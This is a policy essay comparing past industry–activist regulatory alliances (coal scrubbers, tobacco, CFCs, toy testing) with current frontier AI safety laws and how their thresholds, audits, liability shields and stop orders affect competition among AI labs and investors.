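In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units. It chose this limit so that eastern plants could keep burning local high-sulphur coal if they installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Many utilities found it cheaper to bring in low-sulphur coal from the West than to install scrubbers. As Portney describes in *How Not to Create a Job* (1982), this alarmed the United Mine Workers, whose members were mostly in the East, and members of Congress from coal states such as Ohio and West Virginia. They allied with environmentalists, who wanted power plants to scrub all their coal.

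The alliance got what it wanted in the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required new plants to use technology to cut their emissions by a percentage, as well as to stay below a ceiling. Under the EPA's 1979 rules, a new plant had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide that its coal would otherwise release, or at least 70% if this brought emissions below 0.6 pounds.

Suppose a plant burned western coal that would release 1 pound without treatment. That coal had been clean enough for the 1971 limit, but the plant now needed a scrubber anyway. Another plant could burn eastern coal that would release 10 pounds, remove 90% of that, and legally emit 1 pound, the same amount the western coal would release without a scrubber.

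Environmentalists won a tighter standard for new plants, and high-sulphur mines kept their customers. Most utilities in the Midwest and Northeast also did well, because the rule left their old plants lightly controlled and they needed few new ones. According to Joskow and Schmalensee, in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), the big losers were fast-growing states, mainly in the West, which had to pay for cleaning coal that was already low in sulphur.

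Portney estimated the cost of the scrubber rule from figures by the Congressional Budget Office. Under an alternative policy, a new plant in the East could have skipped the scrubber by getting another polluter in its state to cut emissions by at least as much. The air would have been just as clean, and electricity customers would have saved $3.4 billion a year by 2000. The scrubber rule protected 10,603 mining jobs in the regions that would have lost work, so each job cost about $320,000 a year, more than twelve times what a miner earned. These 1982 projections assumed that utilities would find partners to trade with.

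The rule's effect on air quality is disputed. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the rule would cost tens of billions of dollars and that other methods could reach the same goals more cheaply and quickly. They also warned that it might make the air worse in some places, since strict rules for new plants gave utilities a reason to keep old, dirty ones running. Utilities did keep them running, and by 1985, units that did not meet even the 1971 standard produced 83% of power plants' sulphur dioxide. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw* describes how companies ran such plants for decades longer than legislators had expected.

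Smith and Randle's *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) was a reply by an EPA official and a former colleague. Its main objection was that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked a 1978 proposal to require 90% removal everywhere, which the EPA had since relaxed. The agency's models projected that by 1995 the final rule would cut emissions by 14% nationally compared with the 1971 standard, and by at least 3% in every region. But the forecasts depended on a cheaper type of scrubber that utilities were only beginning to build at full scale. If the forecasts were right, this was weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the public gained from the rule but paid far more than it had to.

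The allies soon fell out. In early 1979 the EPA considered lowering the 1.2-pound ceiling, which would have made some of the dirtiest coal unusable in new plants. The National Coal Association and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia objected, and the agency left the ceiling unchanged. The Environmental Defense Fund then sued, alleging that the EPA had given in to political pressure. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981 and found too little evidence that Byrd's pressure had been improper, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981).

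In 1990, Congress set a national cap on power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions, gave the plants tradable permits, and let each company decide how to cut its emissions. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that emissions fell by 36% from 1990 to 2004, while coal plants generated 25% more electricity. Estimates of how much money this saved, compared with rules that prescribed a method, range from 15% to 90%.

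The scrubber requirement outlasted this success. The 1990 law supposedly repealed it, but also barred any new standard that let a plant emit more than the old one allowed. Only a scrubber could guarantee that a plant stayed within that limit. By January 1998 the EPA had not replaced the standard, though Joskow and Schmalensee add that companies weren't pressing for a change, because state rules effectively required scrubbers where new plants were being built.

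### Philip Morris and the anti-smoking campaign

In the tobacco industry, the partners did negotiate. In 1998, when the cigarette maker Philip Morris was facing billions of dollars in lawsuits, one of its lawyers wrote a memo in favour of regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointing out that the government regulates guns without banning them. A consultant added in a 2001 memo that rivals would probably oppose FDA regulation, so Philip Morris could stand out as a good corporate citizen. Roll Call's *How Philip Morris, Tobacco Foes Tied the Knot* (2004) describes both memos and the secret talks that followed.

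Philip Morris negotiated with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group whose president, Matthew Myers, had watched tobacco bills fail for a decade. One round of talks collapsed in the autumn of 2003. Philip Morris said the health side had insisted at the last minute that the FDA be able to ban cigarettes. Myers (2003) called this completely false in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*. Senator Mike DeWine of Ohio then brought the two sides together again. His office arranged most of the conversations, partly because neither side wanted to call the other.

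Philip Morris dropped its opposition to a 1996 FDA rule on selling and marketing cigarettes to young people. In return, the Campaign accepted that only Congress could ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Many other anti-smoking groups refused to take part, and some accused the Campaign of appeasement. Advertising restrictions suited Philip Morris, which had about half of the cigarette market, because smaller brands would find it harder to win its customers. Its competitor R.J. Reynolds called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

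The bill failed in 2004. Its sponsors tried again on 15 February 2007, and President Obama signed the Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. Lobbyists for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had circulated summaries of the 2007 bill before it was public, according to SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*. This shows that Altria had early access to the text, but not that it wrote any of it.

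The law let cigarettes that were on the US market on 15 February 2007, the day the bill was introduced, stay there without FDA review. The maker of a newer product had to show that the product was "substantially equivalent" to an older one or that selling it was appropriate for the protection of public health. Products launched by March 2011 could remain on sale during the review if their makers applied in time.

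The cut-off mattered most for e-cigarettes, which hardly existed in 2007. When the FDA extended its rules to them in 2016, almost none had been on sale early enough to be exempt. Their makers had to apply for permission to sell a product that most researchers consider less harmful than smoking, while Marlboro cigarettes could be sold without it. The FDA estimated that an application for a vaping device would cost more than $400,000 on average. By the middle of 2025 it had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, all from Juul or brands owned by large tobacco companies.

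The health groups helped enforce this barrier. In 2018 the Campaign and several allies sued the FDA for postponing its review of e-cigarettes, and a judge later ordered the agency to speed up. The groups were worried about teenage vaping and weren't trying to protect Marlboro, which fits Yandle's theory that Baptists support rules for moral reasons.

Reynolds and another competitor, Lorillard, opposed the law and sued over its marketing restrictions in 2009. An appeals court upheld most of the law in 2012. Their opposition disproves the claim that "the tobacco industry" wrote the act, but it fits Yandle's theory well, since rivals should oppose a rule that favours the market leader. It is harder to explain why the law was so favourable to Lorillard. Congress banned other flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, the flavour of Lorillard's leading brand, Newport. In 2013, the first two new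 products that the FDA found substantially equivalent were both Lorillard cigarettes. The cut-off protected every established cigarette maker, whether or not it had supported the bill.

According to Givel, a political scientist, health groups expected the law to restrict advertising, strengthen warnings and make tobacco products less harmful. The results were mixed. Adult smoking fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it was already falling before the law passed, and Congress also raised the cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack in 2009. Fifteen years after the law passed, lawsuits were still keeping its graphic warnings off cigarette packs.

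Critics had predicted such delays. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, published in 2009, warned that the FDA would have to consider whether each new standard was technically achievable and whether it would create a black market, and that these requirements would give companies grounds for years of lawsuits. It also objected that the act would preempt state standards for tobacco products, but the act let states restrict sales, and Massachusetts and California have used this power to ban sales of menthol cigarettes.

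### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply. It promised to stop making CFCs if the science showed they were dangerous, but spent most of the next decade disputing the evidence. In 1980 it helped found an industry group to resist further limits, and soon afterwards cut back its own research on substitutes.

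The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs. In September 1986, DuPont and the CFC industry's trade group endorsed international limits on the growth of production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their production by the end of the century.

In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from a treaty restricting CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers feared that Congress would restrict CFCs further while their European competitors carried on as before. A treaty would bind those competitors too. The substitutes would also sell for several times the price of CFCs, and few companies could afford to develop them.

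The timing fits less well with the idea that DuPont planned to get rid of CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a scientific panel convened by NASA reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the Northern Hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Its commercial interests explain fairly well why it preferred a treaty to a purely American law, but the new evidence and the threat to its reputation probably better explain why it gave up CFCs altogether.

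In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, environmentalists won a limit on the total quantity of ozone-destroying chemicals, weighted by how much damage each one does. Companies could choose their own replacements. Producers won a rule that also applied to their foreign competitors, restrictions on trade with countries that did not join, and time to sell hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), less damaging substitutes that the treaty did not limit.

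Consumers and businesses paid more for cooling as CFCs became scarce. The EPA gave its production permits to existing manufacturers for free, so they could profit from the higher prices. Congress recovered some of this money by taxing CFCs from 1990. Richer countries also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch away from CFCs.

The treaty worked. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Production of the chemicals it covers has since fallen by about 99%. In their 2022 assessment, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

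One of the main groups of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too. When Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs in 2020, the Natural Resources Defense Council supported it alongside Honeywell and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's refrigerant business. Both companies were selling the next generation of substitutes.

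### Mattel and the toy-testing law

In the summer of 2007, Mattel recalled about two million Chinese-made toys because of lead paint, which can damage children's brains, and millions more because small magnets could come loose. *Toy Makers Seek Standards for U.S. Safety* (*New York Times*, 2007) reported that the largest American toy makers asked the government that September to make safety testing mandatory. Consumer groups had long wanted stricter rules. Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act in 2008 with only four votes against it across both chambers.

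Angry parents probably mattered more to this result than Mattel did. Legislators had reason to vote against poisoned toys even without a company's donations, and the big toy makers needed to win back their customers' trust. The companies could still influence how the testing would work.

Consumer groups won much lower limits on lead, a ban on several chemicals used to soften plastic, and a requirement that makers of children's products send samples to an accredited outside laboratory. A company could use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that managers could not influence the results. In 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Mattel had lobbied on the bill and gained from this clause, but this does not prove that Mattel wrote it.

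Small manufacturers had no laboratories of their own and far fewer toys over which to spread the cost of testing. A $1,000 test adds a tenth of a cent per toy in a run of a million, but $5 per toy in a run of 200. Makers of wooden toys and children's clothes, many of whom had never used lead paint, formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to protest. Some shops and libraries also worried about old children's books, since the ink in books printed before 1985 could contain lead.

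The commission repeatedly postponed the testing requirements, and Congress amended the law in 2011. The amendment exempted ordinary books from the lead limits and required the commission to find cheaper tests for small manufacturers or exempt them. This relief is limited to companies with annual sales of up to $1 million, and to products they make no more than 7,500 of a year. It does not cover the most serious hazards, such as lead paint. Small manufacturers were therefore able to organise once the law threatened to close their businesses, but they had to fight it for three years.

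The commission counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 financial year and 31 in 2013, and none of the 31 involved lead. The drop suggests that the law helped, though large retailers had also begun to demand more testing after the scandal. It doesn't show that in-house laboratories were as reliable as independent ones.

### How to tell a useful alliance from a harmful one

DuPont's hopes of profit did not stop the ozone treaty from working, so a company's motives are a poor guide to whether a rule will serve the public. The design of the rule is a better one. Four well-known alliances that got their way can't show how often such alliances do harm, but the differences between them suggest some questions to ask about an AI safety rule that both campaigners and companies support:

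1. Can outsiders measure whether the rule is working? Scientists could measure ozone and the gases that destroy it, so governments knew when the first treaty was too weak. Regulators can count AI incidents, but it is much harder to tell whether a rule has made a rare catastrophe less likely.

2. Does the rule require a result or a method? The 1977 law made power plants use scrubbers even if they burned clean coal, while the ozone treaty let companies choose their substitutes. Ackerman and Hassler, as Brady's 1982 review of *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* explains, wanted Congress to hold the EPA to goals and leave the means open. Where nobody can yet measure a result, as with some AI risks, a rule may have to prescribe tests. It should then be easy to replace them with better ones.

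3. Can newcomers comply? The tobacco law spared old cigarettes a review that it demanded of newer and possibly safer products, and the toy law at first charged a workshop as much per test as Mattel. An AI rule deserves suspicion if it exempts existing models, or if its fixed costs are trivial for a frontier lab and ruinous for a new competitor.

4. Will the campaigners stay to see the rule enforced, and will they oppose their ally when their interests diverge? The Environmental Defense Fund went to court when coal companies wanted a looser limit. Campaigners for AI safety would need the money and expertise to check what labs do after a bill passes, and enough independence to criticise a lab that had helped to pass it.

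## How the details of a safety rule create winners and losers

Two AI safety laws with the same purpose can burden different companies. A law that regulates models leaves most of the work to the few companies that develop them, while a law that regulates uses leaves it to the hospitals, banks and employers that rely on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that regulating uses can be just as onerous. Who bears the burden of a frontier AI law also depends heavily on smaller choices, such as whether a duty begins at $500 million in revenue or applies to everyone.

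### What a $20 million duty costs each lab

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a burden it has to carry itself, as long as its competitors suffer more. Suppose the burden pushes up the market price by Δp and the company's own average cost by Δc. If the company still sells q units, its profit changes by

q × (Δp − Δc)

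It comes out ahead whenever the price rises by more than its own cost.

Now imagine a law that makes a lab spend $20 million a year on tests, paperwork and audits, whatever its size.

| Lab's yearly revenue | Share of revenue if every lab must comply | Share if the law exempts labs with up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
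| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The largest lab could recover the money by raising its prices by 0.1%. If its competitors' troubles let it charge 1% more without losing customers, it would take in another $200 million and end up $180 million better off. This would probably take a while, because a fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer and so gives the smaller labs no immediate reason to raise their prices. The largest lab gains only when some of them give up or investors stop funding new ones.

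The exemption moves the $50 million lab from the worst position to the best. The disadvantage now falls on the $600 million lab, which pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the market leader does, while its smaller competitors pay nothing.

The exemption also makes a lab's costs jump when it grows past the threshold. If a lab keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it earns $100 million on sales of $500 million. On sales of $600 million it earns $120 million but spends $20 million on compliance, so its profit is still $100 million. Companies do respond to such jumps. French labour law adds many duties at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stop at 49. But a lab that doubles its sales every year is unlikely to limit its growth to save $20 million. The jump probably matters more to a slow-growing company that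 trains a large model as a sideline.

The $20 million is an assumption, and published estimates are lower. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about $100 an hour, a lawyer's wage in a Californian cost study, the highest figure is roughly $280,000, or 0.6% of revenue for the $50 million lab. Rinehart, a critic of the bill, got the hour estimates by asking language models to read the June 2025 version, so they are rough guesses.

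Official estimates aren't much better. The Commerce Department once proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and estimated that this would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Three business groups replied that this was far too low, according to Rinehart's earlier essay *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*. The essay also cites a government review of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

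A figure of 17% often comes up in debates about the EU's AI Act, for instance in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025). It is an estimate of how much the rules would add to the cost of developing "high-risk" systems, so it doesn't apply to frontier models. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces it to a study that the European Commission ordered before publishing its draft law.

None of these estimates includes the cost of delaying a release. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If a product would bring in a tenth of that, a required test that delayed its release by a week would postpone about $38 million in sales. Large labs may therefore care more about clauses that can hold up a release than about paperwork.

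### Where the thresholds lie

California and New York set their revenue thresholds at $500 million, as Illinois does, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither law targets small developers. New York's legislature had passed a test based on the cost of computing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the governor and legislative leaders agreed to replace it with the revenue test when the bill was signed. The change helped labs with rich backers and few customers, because a test based on training costs could have covered them despite their low revenue. Safe Superintelligence, for example, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product.

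The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, a month after the discussion draft, classifies developers by both revenue and spending. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It counts as very large above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The labs with revenue of $600 million and $50 million a year would both count as large if they had spent the $1 billion, but a lab with no revenue would still not count, however much it spent. Large developers need a safety plan and a yearly audit, and very large ones also need continuous assessment by a federally licensed verifier. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish a report on each model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

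Under the bill, officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, has warned that thresholds based on computing costs can catch harmless models and miss risky smaller ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. The group is right about the problem, but letting officials adjust the thresholds in both directions would address it better than letting them only raise them.

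### Licences and audits

Under a licensing rule, a lab needs permission before it trains or releases a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), which describes how licensing could work, notes that training a frontier model already cost around a hundred million dollars, too much for most companies. Licensing would make little difference to companies that can't afford to compete, but it could matter a great deal to one that has just raised enough money, because officials could delay or refuse its application while established labs kept selling their models.

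Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to register, name its main owners and pay a fee, or face a penalty of $10,000 a day. Officials would not judge its models before accepting the registration.

Any audit mandate brings auditors customers, and the bill's licensing of verifiers could also limit their number and raise their fees. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen this danger, because the bill would require Congress's audit office to report every year on barriers to entering the market.

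Among the labs, the winners are harder to identify. The heavier federal audits would fall on the largest labs, the opposite of what a lab trying to raise its rivals' costs would want. Illinois has a single threshold, and from 2028 a lab that crosses it must hire an auditor within 90 days. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law as one of the strongest of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a fierce technology lobby against the law that did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

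This pattern fits the theory that leading labs like rules that hurt smaller rivals, but it also fits the simpler explanation that these two labs already did most of what the law required. The NYU centre says New York's audit clause was lost because of months of negotiations that had "heavy industry influence". If so, at least some powerful companies thought audits would do them more harm than good.

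### Liability shields

A liability shield protects a company from lawsuits, usually in return for meeting some standard. Its value depends on how much the company has to lose. Suppose a lab has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. A lab that could pay the full amount faces an expected cost of $10 million a year, so a complete shield is worth about that much to it. A lab with $200 million in assets would go bankrupt, so its expected loss is only $200,000 a year. If the shield required a certificate that cost $1 million, only the richer lab would buy one. Accident victims would lose more from a shield for that lab, because it could have paid them in full.

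SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed something similar. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models as safe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected that labs could certify their own models and then use the certificate as a defence in court. Labs would not have issued the certificates themselves, but the bodies that did would have had labs as customers.

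The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers instead of labs. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the model's licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct. A verifier that had followed the government's rules would be protected. Few insurers would cover a catastrophe, so this protection could attract more verifiers and make their services cheaper. It would also remove one reason to be thorough, although a careless verifier could still lose its licence.

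The state laws give labs a narrower protection. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts. Someone harmed by a model may still sue for negligence, but can't sue a lab just for breaking its safety plan.

### Open-weight models and emergency orders

Limits on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, would help labs that charge for access to closed models by weakening a cheap substitute. The limits would hurt start-ups and researchers who build on free models. They might also hurt American developers of open models, if their customers could switch to foreign ones such as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025.

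A law can restrict open models without mentioning them. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but a lab can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. After protests, legislators limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California dropped the duty from SB 53. The EU instead favored open models by exempting them from some paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

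The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which courts could hear only constitutional objections. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. The penalty for ignoring an order would be up to $10 million a day.

If a lab depended entirely on the model, a 45-day stop would cost it 12% of its yearly revenue, or about $2.5 billion for the $20 billion lab and $74 million for the $600 million lab. A large lab is more likely to have other models to sell and cash to live on. The power has no revenue threshold, so it would reach small developers too. Competitors would gain the stopped lab's customers, so they have a reason to report its failings, and the bill would let anyone do so confidentially.

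The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it might not apply to an unrelated person who has downloaded a copy.

Labs would get something in return, because the bill would forbid the president and every federal agency to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. A lab that fears improvised orders from the White House could be better off with a formal procedure that has deadlines and hearings.

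### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how digital regulation affects competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies can collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies, or vendors, that websites use to show advertisements, host videos and count visitors. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 websites through a connection that appeared to be French and recorded each site's vendors. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors on average. They were more likely to keep the big vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so the vendor market became 17% more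 concentrated.

By the end of the year, both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall. In advertising, which regulators watched most closely, concentration had risen by 25% and was still 6% above its earlier level. The study had no clean comparison group, so its long-run results are less certain than the sudden drop in May. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the effect may have faded because websites realised nobody was enforcing the law. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, a study of more than 110,000 websites over 18 months, also found that Google gained market share while most other vendors lost it.

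The law seems to have hit new products harder. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

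The overall burden was much lighter for established companies. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* compared European firms with similar American ones and estimated that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Surveys cited in ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* put typical compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. Compliance costs therefore rose with company size, unlike the flat $20 million in the example above, but probably more slowly than revenue.

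These results carry over only partly to frontier AI laws. The GDPR applied to tiny app makers as well as to Google, whereas the state AI laws put their heaviest duties on labs with more than $500 million in revenue. There were also few frontier labs before any of these laws existed, mainly because training is expensive. The GDPR is a better guide to what could happen if legislators removed the thresholds or regulated everyone who uses AI.

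Part of this evidence may apply even to rules with thresholds. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose because of websites' choice of vendors, whether or not the sites asked visitors for consent. One likely reason is that big vendors seemed legally safer. A hospital choosing an AI model might similarly prefer a lab with a published safety plan and a clean audit, even if the law required neither from smaller labs.

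### Do safety rules protect the largest labs?

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. It sounded to many critics as if a leading company was asking the government to keep competitors out. The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation a few weeks later in *Why AI Will Save the World*, which used Yandle's theory to cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

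The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that competition gives incumbent AI companies a motive to seek rules that burden their rivals, with sincere safety advocates supplying the moral case. It points to leadership in AI passing back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and to a fall of about 80% in quality-adjusted prices since 2023. R Street would rather leave AI safety to insurers and private standard-setters. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Study: Europe's Aggressive Privacy Regulations Are Killing App Innovation*, used the app research to revive an older warning that the GDPR would entrench the largest technology companies.

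Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, likewise argues that the field has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, describes the harms that could follow, and criticises several proposed remedies. This potential is a good reason to read bills carefully, but it is not evidence that any particular law is captured. The definition also focuses attention on existing rules rather than those that companies prevented.

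Many experts worry more about the rules that companies prevent or weaken. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on certain goals. OpenAI's record supports this concern. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. The AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which applied only to the most expensive models, fifteen months after Altman had called regulation "essential". In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

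Altman's licensing proposal was also narrower than critics often suggest. Six days after the hearing, he and two colleagues wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop less capable models without licences or audits. By mid-2026, OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the content of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). None of those three laws requires a licence.

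Accusations of capture can serve an industry too. A company that would have to pay for a safety rule can exploit distrust of big business by calling the rule a gift to big business, even though big business opposes it. Andreessen's firm, a backer of the super PAC Leading the Future, invests in AI companies. This doesn't make Andreessen wrong about licensing, but the firm's motives deserve as much suspicion as Altman's.

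A law can also be worth having even if it reduces the profits of leading labs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing businesses. The developer may spend too little on safety, because part of the benefit goes to those businesses and their customers. A minimum standard increases spending on safety, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

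So far, the evidence is weak that the safety laws states have passed protect the largest labs, because these laws exempt small labs from their most expensive duties and seem cheap to follow. The claim is more plausible for a licensing scheme, which no state has enacted. The current laws are most likely to hurt labs with revenue just above $500 million, but nobody has published what compliance costs them.

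Researchers could find better evidence by starting with successive drafts of the rules and the letters that companies sent about them. A leading lab's request to lower the revenue threshold or restrict open models would support R Street's view, while requests to raise the threshold or remove the audit would support the experts who fear weak rules. If labs disclosed what they spend on compliance, researchers could also compare the burden on large and small labs. There are so few labs that statistics on who enters or leaves the market may never be conclusive. Labs have many more customers, so once Illinois audits begin in 2028, researchers could check whether hospitals and banks move to audited labs, as websites moved to Google.

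## AI companies and their investors

AI companies and investors want different safety rules partly because they make money in different ways, so a rule that costs one of them money can earn money for another. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to models they run themselves. Nvidia sells chips to any lab that can pay, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many technology companies, including OpenAI.

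### What each kind of company has to gain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep control of their best models. They can change or withdraw a model and monitor how customers use it. Any rule that depends on this kind of control, like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, therefore favours these companies over open-weight developers.

Meta began releasing its Llama models with open weights in 2023. It earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it could afford to give away what OpenAI sells. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta cited legal uncertainty and duties that went beyond the AI Act. Its refusal is roughly what one would expect from an open-weight developer, but a closed lab could raise the same objections. In April 2026 Meta released its new flagship model, Muse Spark, without the weights. If it keeps its best models closed,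 its interests will move closer to OpenAI's.

Nvidia benefits when more companies train and run models, whoever owns them. Its clearest conflict with the labs is over exports. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for a federal law, asks Washington to strengthen export controls on advanced chips and close loopholes. That would hold back OpenAI's Chinese competitors at Nvidia's expense. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure.

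Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power and own stakes in AI labs. A strict law could lower the value of those stakes, but their cloud businesses would still have customers if one lab fell behind another. Duties on suppliers of computing power, like those in SB 1047, could hurt these companies most. If a bill leaves suppliers out, the companies can leave most of the arguing to the labs.

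Venture funds usually earn most of their profit from the few companies they back that become huge. An exemption for small companies is worth less to them than it seems, because it ends just as a company starts to pay off. This could explain why Andreessen Horowitz still doesn't support rules that exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The firm also invests in cryptocurrency. *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* (Duong, 2026) reports that the firm and its executives gave large sums to both Leading the Future and Fairshake, the main super PAC for crypto companies.

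Small labs face the collective action problem that Mancur Olson described, because there are many of them and each gains little from paying for a lobbying campaign. They mostly depend on investors and trade groups to speak for them, but investors may not want the same rules as the labs. For example, an investor with shares in both OpenAI and a young lab would not welcome a strict rule that applied only to OpenAI, though the young lab might.

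### The OpenAI and Anthropic plans compared

OpenAI published its plan on 2 June 2026. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) published its own, the Advanced AI Framework. Both companies want large labs to publish safety plans, submit to outside checks and protect whistleblowers. They differ most over whether the government should be able to stop a release.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
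| Who must comply | "Large" frontier developers, with no figures | Developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research that makes the other three worse |
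| Testing | A federal centre evaluates the most capable models before release, once it has the capacity | Labs test their own models and publish the results |
| Outside checks | A yearly audit, plus periodic assessments by certified organisations | An independent evaluator regularly reviews the lab's latest risk report |
| Power to stop a model | None | Several options, including fines, bans on new releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use |
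| Incident reports | Required, with no deadline | Required within 15 days |
| State laws | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan |
| Lawsuits | No blanket protection for labs | Compliance with federal law gives no immunity under state law |

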